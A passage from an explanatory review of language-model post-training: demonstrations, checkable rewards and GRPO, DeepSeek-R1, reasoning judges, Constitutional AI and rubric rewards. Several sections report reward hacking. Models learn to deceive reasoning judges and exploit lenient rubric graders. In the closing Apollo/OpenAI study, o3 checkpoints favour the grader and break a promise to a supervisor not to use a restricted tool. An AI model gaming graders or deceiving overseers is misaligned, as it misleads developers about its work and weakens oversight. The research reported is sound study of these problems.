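LIMO and s1 also trained Qwen models on text that other models had written, yet the trained models' GPQA scores rose. Those demonstrations taught careful reasoning, which helps on GPQA, so the benefit may have outweighed any damage. An annotator's writing may be just as unlike the student model's own and could cause similar damage, but De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test human demonstrations.

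A few demonstrations may be enough to teach a model a format, but the model won't necessarily learn from them when to use it, even if the format is simple. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place also raised the rate, to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why.

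### Where annotators still need to write

For tasks that pretraining covers well, annotators probably need to write few demonstrations. Pretraining data includes many condolence notes, so a few dozen good examples might be enough to set the tone and length. A company's unpublished rules on what managers may promise a bereaved employee aren't in that data, so somebody has to supply them in demonstrations or in the prompt, however well the model already writes.

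A small dataset can still take a lot of work. The LIMO team chose its 817 problems from tens of millions, using several models to remove the easy ones. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 50.0% on AIME when trained on their 1,000 selected examples, but 36.7% when trained on 1,000 chosen at random from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues warn that writing examples of LIMA's quality takes a great deal of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

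## Experiments with checkable rewards and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets a developer train a model without paying anyone to write or judge answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes RLVR as an attempt to stop models from exploiting flaws in reward models, and limits its use to mathematics and programming tasks that are easy to check.

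### Four attempts at a date

Suppose a model answers the prompt "write 6 December 2026 in the form 2026-12-06" four times. A program gives each answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward with the average of its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation. The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage.

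| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2026-12-06 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2026-06-12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 06-12-2026 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 December 2026 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely, with a KL penalty and a limit on the size of each step. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

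If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore need prompts that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

People still choose the prompts and write the tests. Their decisions, such as whether a correct date inside a full sentence earns the reward, affect what the model learns.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

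The central experiment came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human demonstrations would hold the model back, because people often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering. They used a template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They gave equal weight in the reward to a correct final answer and to following this format, and did not score the content of the reasoning.

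The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which produced about 5.3 million answers, all marked by software. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At rental prices, the computation cost about $202,000, not counting pretraining. That is less than half Lambert's figure for a small contract for human comparisons.

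R1-Zero learned to reason at length without demonstrations in post-training, but its pretraining data contained many. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this data included a lot of mathematics and code, some of it with worked reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. They think this allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. LIMO and s1 also support this explanation. The experiment therefore shows that DeepSeek didn't have to commission demonstrations of reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without examples.

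The questions also still relied on people's work. DeepSeek's reasoning set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, so in mathematics it trained only on problems with a final answer that could be checked. Later, the team used a language model to draft tests for 7,655 more programming problems and filtered them using existing submissions. It discarded tests that correct programs failed and kept those that only incorrect programs failed.

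### What DeepSeek added back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team then fine-tuned the base model on them.
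2. It trained the model with checkable rewards again, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model afresh on about 800,000 answers. About 600,000 were reasoning answers that the stage 2 model had written and that had passed a check. The rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and partly came from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.
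4. It ran reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps with checkable rewards, and in the last 400 steps added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table shows the scores after each stage. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 (rewritten demonstrations) | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
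| R1 after stage 2 (checkable rewards) | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 (800,000 answers) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 (checkable and preference rewards) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

In stage 1, annotators again worked as writers, but they supplied a readable style while the mathematics came from R1-Zero. The resulting model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics. The researchers attribute this weakness to the small number of demonstrations. In stage 2, checkable rewards added 15 points on AIME but only about 6 on AlpacaEval, whereas stage 4 added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval.

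Stage 4 again used judgements of answers, but a language model made them. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The judging prompts followed the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model also compares answers. R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in this stage, and some of that gain may come from training on the benchmark's own criteria. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are better evidence that people liked the finished model. In late January 2025, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style.

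The team limited the preference rewards to 400 steps because longer training led the model to exploit the helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues write that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human annotation to create demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that every reward for an uncheckable task is a proxy, which a model can satisfy without reasoning any better.

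### Reasoning before writing

Even if checkable rewards can't measure good writing, a model that has learned to reason might use that ability to write better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R2-Write* by comparing reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Language models scored the writing.

| Models | WritingBench, direct → reasoning | AIME 2025, direct → reasoning |
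|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

AIME left far more room for improvement, which exaggerates the contrast. But reasoning still added 7 to 10 points on MATH 500, where the models that answered directly already scored around 90%.

The models also reasoned differently about the two kinds of task. In mathematics they often checked their work and went back to correct it, while in writing they mostly planned. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a theory of why reasoning helps when the hard part is choosing the right path among plausible steps towards a small set of valid answers. According to the paper, the theory may not cover creative writing, where the range of acceptable answers is very large.

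Liu and colleagues note that some faults in writing can still be found by checking, such as repetition, factual errors and missed requirements. A model that reread its condolence note could detect that the prompt never mentioned a mother. To train a model to check its writing this way, they had one model write a draft and another criticise it against a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt. The first model then rephrased the criticism as its own second thoughts and revised the draft. They kept the revisions that raised the score, then trained Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. However, ordinary distillation followed by reinforcement learning reached 80.2, so the self-criticism seems to account for less than a third of the gain.

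*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes another approach, which starts with an existing good answer and works backwards to reasoning that could have led to it. This turns an ordinary demonstration into a demonstration of how to think about a vague task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way scored 73.1 on WritingBench, only slightly above plain Qwen3-8B.

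Scores from model judges may not match what readers like. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written each story. The researchers also had language models score the stories. The table shows how often each group preferred the reasoning model's story.

| Comparison | Human readers | Model judges |
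|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the three human results was clearly different from an even split. The comparison between R1 and V3 is the best test of post-training for reasoning, because the two models share a base model and differ mainly in that training. Readers slightly preferred V3. Giving GPT-5 about one and a half times as much reasoning changed its share by only 2.9 points. The readers agreed with one another little more than by chance. The researchers think this reflects real differences in taste, since the readers seemed to give different weight to qualities such as empathy and complexity.

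The study had so few readers that it could have missed a modest benefit. But it is a strong warning about model judges, since the researchers had chosen theirs for agreeing with human ratings of older stories. It also makes the small gains on WritingBench harder to trust. High scores on checkable tasks show that a model can learn a great deal from a reliable test, but they are weak evidence that it will write better condolence notes, except where a note has faults that the model can find by checking.

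### Judges that reason before scoring

Longer reasoning might help more with judging answers than with writing them. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes criteria suited to the prompt, then criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. During training, it received a reward of 1 if it scored the preferred answer highest and −1 if it didn't. Its judgements could therefore be checked against existing preference labels, though their quality still depends on whoever supplied those labels.

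Because the written criteria vary from one attempt to the next, the researchers could also have the model judge the same answers 32 times and add up the scores. In one version, a second reward model picked the better half of these judgements. The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with an ordinary reward model trained on comparable data. All the models started from Google's Gemma 2 27B. The last column averages four benchmarks, including the two shown.

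| Judge | Human preferences | Correct answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 65.3 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half of 32 judgements | 67.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM did better on average, and extra computation helped, but the ordinary reward model predicted human preferences slightly better than even the version that used the most computation. Very long reasoning didn't help much. On a sample of 300 test items, DeepSeek-R1 judged less accurately than a smaller model the team had fine-tuned for judging.

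Later studies find that reasoning helps a judge mainly when there is something to verify. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) added written reasoning to an ordinary reward model and found the largest gains in mathematics, science, code and prompts designed to mislead. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of answers about images and also found that reasoning helped more with checkable problems than with open-ended answers, where it slightly reduced the performance of one model of about 30 billion parameters. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which studied individual cases, suggests this may be because reasoning is redundant when the better answer is obvious and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

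These tests used fixed sets of answers, whereas training pushes a model towards answers that its judge scores highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with a design like Gao and colleagues'. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the "true" scores.

Training against small judges that didn't reason led to the familiar over-optimisation. Training against small judges that did reason raised the scores given by gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the judges. The deception also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters outscored far more capable ones at creative writing. Using a stronger judge had made the problem harder to detect without removing it.

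### Hard fuzzy tasks at Anthropic

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike also wrote that the researchers didn't really know the reason for Anthropic's lack of progress on these tasks in 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods built on reasoning didn't help.

The guess fits the studies of judges. The tasks people can label most easily are those they can judge without much work, and a judge gains little from thinking longer about them. If so, we can learn little from Anthropic's results about tasks that are hard enough to need reasoning, because nobody has good labels for them. But Leike didn't publish the experiments, so outsiders can't rule out other explanations, such as noisy labels.

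Leike was most concerned about research taste, the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. He suggested that if taste became a bottleneck in automating AI safety research, Anthropic could probably make "some targeted research taste SL data", meaning demonstrations for supervised learning. People would then be writing demonstrations again, for a vague task at the limit of what models can do. He also suggested avoiding the need for taste by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones.

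In a published reply, the AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau argued that as models become more capable, their judgement on fuzzy tasks may get worse. Human data currently connects checkable work to vaguer skills. Mathematicians, for example, explain their proofs in ordinary language, so a model can learn what a good explanation of a correct proof looks like. No such examples exist for work beyond human ability, so developers have to rely more on preference data, which Pfau called "a much shakier training signal". He also warned that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers working independently can correct one another.

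Leike answered that automating research at a human level doesn't require going far beyond human ability, and that developers can collect the necessary data from alignment researchers. He left the problem of going much further to the automated researchers. So the two disagree less about today's models than about whether human-level automated researchers would be reliable enough to solve that problem. Bowkis and colleagues share Pfau's doubts. They see two main ways to train models on fuzzy tasks that people can't supervise well. Developers can rely on models to generalise from easier tasks, or develop methods that help people supervise harder ones. They argue that both approaches face new problems when the task is alignment research.

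### Research taste since January 2026

Anthropic's next experiment, *Automated alignment researchers* (April 2026), set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Progress on this problem is measurable, so evaluating it did not require research taste. Leike (2026) explained on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and does take taste to evaluate. The team chose this problem partly because progress on it could help agents with fuzzier work.

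In August, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how well models judge research proposals. It collected experienced safety researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals, concentrating on cases where people agreed. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

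Models also differ from researchers in the ideas they propose. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the human level. The models often identified the right topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers took. This comparison measures similarity to human research, and an idea that nobody pursued could still be good.

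*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that research taste can't be trained with human preferences or model judges, because people only find out later whether an idea was good. Two projects have tried to use such delayed results as labels. One of them, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), pairs papers from the same field and year and treats the one with many more citations as preferred. A judge trained on these pairs then provides the reward for training a model to propose ideas. Citations are plentiful, but citation counts also favour fashionable topics.

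In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models predict which of two ideas worked better in practice. The labels come from experimental results rather than anyone's opinion, so each prediction can be checked. Models that reasoned first did only about 3% better than those that answered directly. This result gives some support to Leike's guess.

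Nobody seems to have published a test of Leike's proposed demonstrations, but early evidence suggests that models can learn a researcher's taste from judgements. *TIGER* (2026) trained reward models on individual researchers' ratings of ideas. For two researchers with PhD-level training, models trained on their own ratings predicted their preferences 77% and 80% of the time. A model trained on the other researcher's ratings was right about 75% of the time for each. Models trained on language models' ratings were right 54% to 67% of the time for the first researcher and 46% to 62% for the second. Two people are too few to generalise from, but for these two, human judgements contained information that the language models' judgements lacked.

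## Experiments that hand human judgement to a model through principles and rubrics

An annotator who compares hundreds of condolence notes applies much the same standards to each pair. If people can write those standards down, a language model can apply them to as many notes as a developer likes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested this idea in *Constitutional AI* by training an assistant without human judgements about which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

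### Constitutional AI

The researchers started with a model that they had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, this model produced demonstrations:

1. It answered a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticised its own answer according to a principle drawn at random.
3. It rewrote the answer to deal with the criticism, then repeated the last two steps with new principles until it had four revisions.
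4. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, a model produced comparisons:

1. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A feedback model read both answers and a randomly drawn principle, and chose the less harmful answer.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

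The principles replaced only human judgements about harm. People still wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 provocative prompts, and the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave to each choice, which provides more information than a click. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 0.8, the reward model's loss is lowest when A's score is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A single AI judgement can therefore indicate the size of a preference, which in the Bradley-Terry model is otherwise estimated from how often people agree. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, a difference in scores of at most 0.41, worked better.

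Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgements of both qualities. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones such as "I can't answer that", while the human judgements of harm came from an earlier project without this instruction. Annotators in that project had often rewarded evasion. The result therefore doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do, but it does show a practical advantage of written principles, since a developer who changes its mind can edit a sentence instead of collecting new comparisons.

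The exact principles seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Using more of them didn't raise the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals, and large models revised almost as well without criticising first. Presumably the model had already learned from pretraining what people consider harmful, and the principles mainly prompted it to use that knowledge.

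Training for too long led to over-optimisation. The assistant became too harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though they didn't measure the effect.

### AI feedback and human feedback

Researchers soon used AI feedback to judge general quality as well as harm. Lambert lists a 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues among the early studies that claimed AI feedback could fully replace human comparisons, especially for chat. Later studies with broader tests, including reasoning, found that it worked best to send most comparisons to a model and the hard ones to people.

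Model judgements are attractive because they cost far less than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between $1 and more than $10, while one by a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model.

Lambert also reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. The difference matters because averaging reduces noise but not bias. If n judges make independent errors, the expected squared error of their average score is

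error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose people's scores for a condolence note have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and a model's scores have a bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09. The mean squared error of a single score is 1.01 for a person and 0.25 for the model. Averaging 25 scores reduces the error to 0.05 for people and 0.16 for the model. So a model's judgement may be better than one annotator's and still be a worse target for a large training set, where its bias affects every label. The rule is only rough, since annotators also share biases, such as trusting answers that sound confident.

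*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method for deciding which comparisons to send to people. The researchers built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored each model on RewardBench, a test for reward models. They then fitted a formula that predicts this score from the kinds of comparison that people labelled, for example how many had long prompts or very similar answers. The formula let them search many mixtures without training a reward model on each.

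The best mixture used human labels for only about 37% of the comparisons and outperformed a dataset labelled entirely by people. Miranda reports similar patterns for three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with a moderate safety concern or moderately complex instructions. This may be because simple prompts don't need human labels, while very complex ones are at least as hard for people as for models. But the researchers chose the mixtures to do well on RewardBench and measured the gain on the same benchmark, so the advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

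### A rubric for the condolence note

Anthropic applied the same 16 principles to every prompt. A rubric instead lists weighted criteria for a single prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing, where examiners use them to break an overall impression into separate points that different markers can check.

In training, a language model reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. A common formula is

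reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

with every weight counted as a positive number. Suppose the rubric for the condolence note gives 5 for acknowledging the father's death, 3 for a specific offer of help, and −2 for mentioning a person or event that wasn't in the prompt. The total weight is 10. A note that meets only the first criterion scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7 if it avoids the fault and 5/10 = 0.5 if it doesn't.

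*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a different formula. It subtracts the weight of any faults, divides by the positive weights alone and replaces negative results with zero. The table compares the two formulas.

| Note | Faults avoided count as points | Faults subtract points |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death, offers help | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Acknowledges the death, offers help, invents a mother | 0.80 | 0.75 |
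| Acknowledges the death only | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Acknowledges the death, invents a mother | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Blank page | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The first formula gives a blank page 0.2 for containing no inventions. Both formulas still give these five notes exactly the same advantages, because GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt and rescales them. A more serious problem is that both formulas score a note with an offer and an invented mother above an honest note without an offer. A weighted sum lets good features compensate for a fault, but a bereaved colleague might not think the offer makes up for the invention.

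Partial scores also reduce the number of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, from which GRPO learns nothing. If each of G answers passes a pass-or-fail test with probability p, they all get the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.1 and eight answers per group, all eight are bad in 43% of groups. A rubric can still rank them by how bad they are.

### Physicians' rubrics and models' rubrics

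The best-known human rubrics come from HealthBench, a test that Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Writing ten criteria takes more thought than choosing the better of two answers, but a developer can use the criteria to grade any number of answers, including those from future models.

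In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can also write rubrics. One of their 20,166 medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis during the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. A language model turned that answer into a rubric, with 5 points each for the formula and the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose is smaller, and fewer for details.

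The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. In their main experiments, rubric rewards improved scores over rewards from a model that rated each answer from 1 to 10, by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions. Using the same general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt worked less well than writing rubrics for each prompt.

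In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare models' rubrics with physicians'.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Model rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Model rates each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that hadn't seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
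| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that had seen the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by models worked about as well as those written by physicians when the model was given a good answer to work from, and noticeably less well when it wasn't. This suggests a new use for demonstrations, as source material for rubrics. Training a model to imitate the experts' answers gave the worst result in the table, while training it with rubrics based on reference answers gave the best. People still supplied example answers, but the model in training learned what was good about them instead of copying their words.

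Two details make the result less certain. HealthBench marks answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from the rubrics written by models, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the models wrote these criteria poorly, because writing them well requires predicting how an answer will go wrong, which often takes human experience.

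Rubrics can also help with instructions that have no single correct answer. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted a checklist from each instruction and had language models and small programs check responses against the items. Of the methods they tested, only this one improved an already capable model on all five benchmarks, with gains of 3 to 6 points on three of them.

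### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Researchers at Scale AI, including Gunjal, later studied how models exploit rubrics. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, applied them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

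At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

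During training with the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds, each about a third of the total. When grading the condolence note, the judge might give credit when the note meets only half of a two-part criterion, credit sympathy that the note only implies, or accept "let me know if you need anything" as a specific offer of help. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

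A more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric itself leaves something out. The researchers asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

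Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because people and models writing a rubric can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should include and only 8.6% on correctness and things it should avoid. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the criteria for correctness and what to avoid. Answers also became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

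This also affects how to read the earlier successes, because HealthBench's own rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on things to include. A model can therefore raise its HealthBench score while its answers get worse in other ways. However, no people compared the answers in this part of the study. The panel's preferences without a rubric could be biased, though a model judge would be expected to favour long answers, and here the panel preferred the shorter ones. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem.

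### Better judges, gates and changing criteria

Using the stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities become closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. This measure requires no outside judge, yet it followed the panel's scores closely and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run.

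In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the judge less to decide. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts the value from the response and a program checks it. The model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. They also set the whole reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. If "invents nothing" were essential in the condolence rubric, the note with the invented mother would score 0 instead of 0.8, below the honest note without an offer.

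On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, models trained with this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models trained with checkable rewards alone. Yu and colleagues also found that the method reduced false credits that a model could exploit. But the gain is modest, and because such tests mostly have answer keys, it is little evidence of how the method would work on tasks without them, such as writing condolence notes.

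Another approach is to compare answers instead of scoring each one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a model identify how two answers differ and write criteria for that pair only. A judge then gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 to 2, and a program combines the verdicts using the weights w:

preference = Σ wv / Σ w

If one condolence note is a little warmer than another (v = 1, weight 3) but invents a mother (v = −2, weight 5), its weighted average is (3 − 10)/8, or about −0.9, so it loses. Jia and colleagues report the best results on four tests of reward models and steady gains when they used the method for training.

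In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) combine comparisons with criteria that change during training. They found that a fixed rubric stopped improving a small model's stories after a few hundred steps, even though the reward kept rising. An answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. They start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps, always giving the newest criterion half of the total weight. With three criteria, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. An unchanged copy of the starting model judges the answers, so the method relies entirely on that model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one.

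| Training | FictionBench, wins against the starting model | Second writing benchmark, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B) | – | 77.0 |
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Comparisons and changing criteria | 73.9% | 80.9 |

People also preferred the new model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, which is unusually good evidence in this area because it doesn't depend on a model judge. The advantage over a fixed rubric is less certain, because it was large on FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, but tiny on the second benchmark. The table also doesn't show how much of the effect came from comparing answers and how much from changing the criteria. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, likewise reports that criteria drawn from a model's latest outputs beat fixed rubrics written by people, but its abstract gives no figures.

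### Models that follow the grader

All these remedies improve the reward, but they don't determine whether a model learns to write well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two outcomes look the same as long as the grader rewards good writing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, ran the study with OpenAI. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users or developers prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. They chose this method because a capable model may treat a statement about the grader in its prompt as a test.

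*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, gives the measure as

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that served users or developers would have a negative gap.

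The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

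A second experiment gave the models a reason to be dishonest. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

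The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it much less honest. The 9% suggests that the model behaved honestly mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

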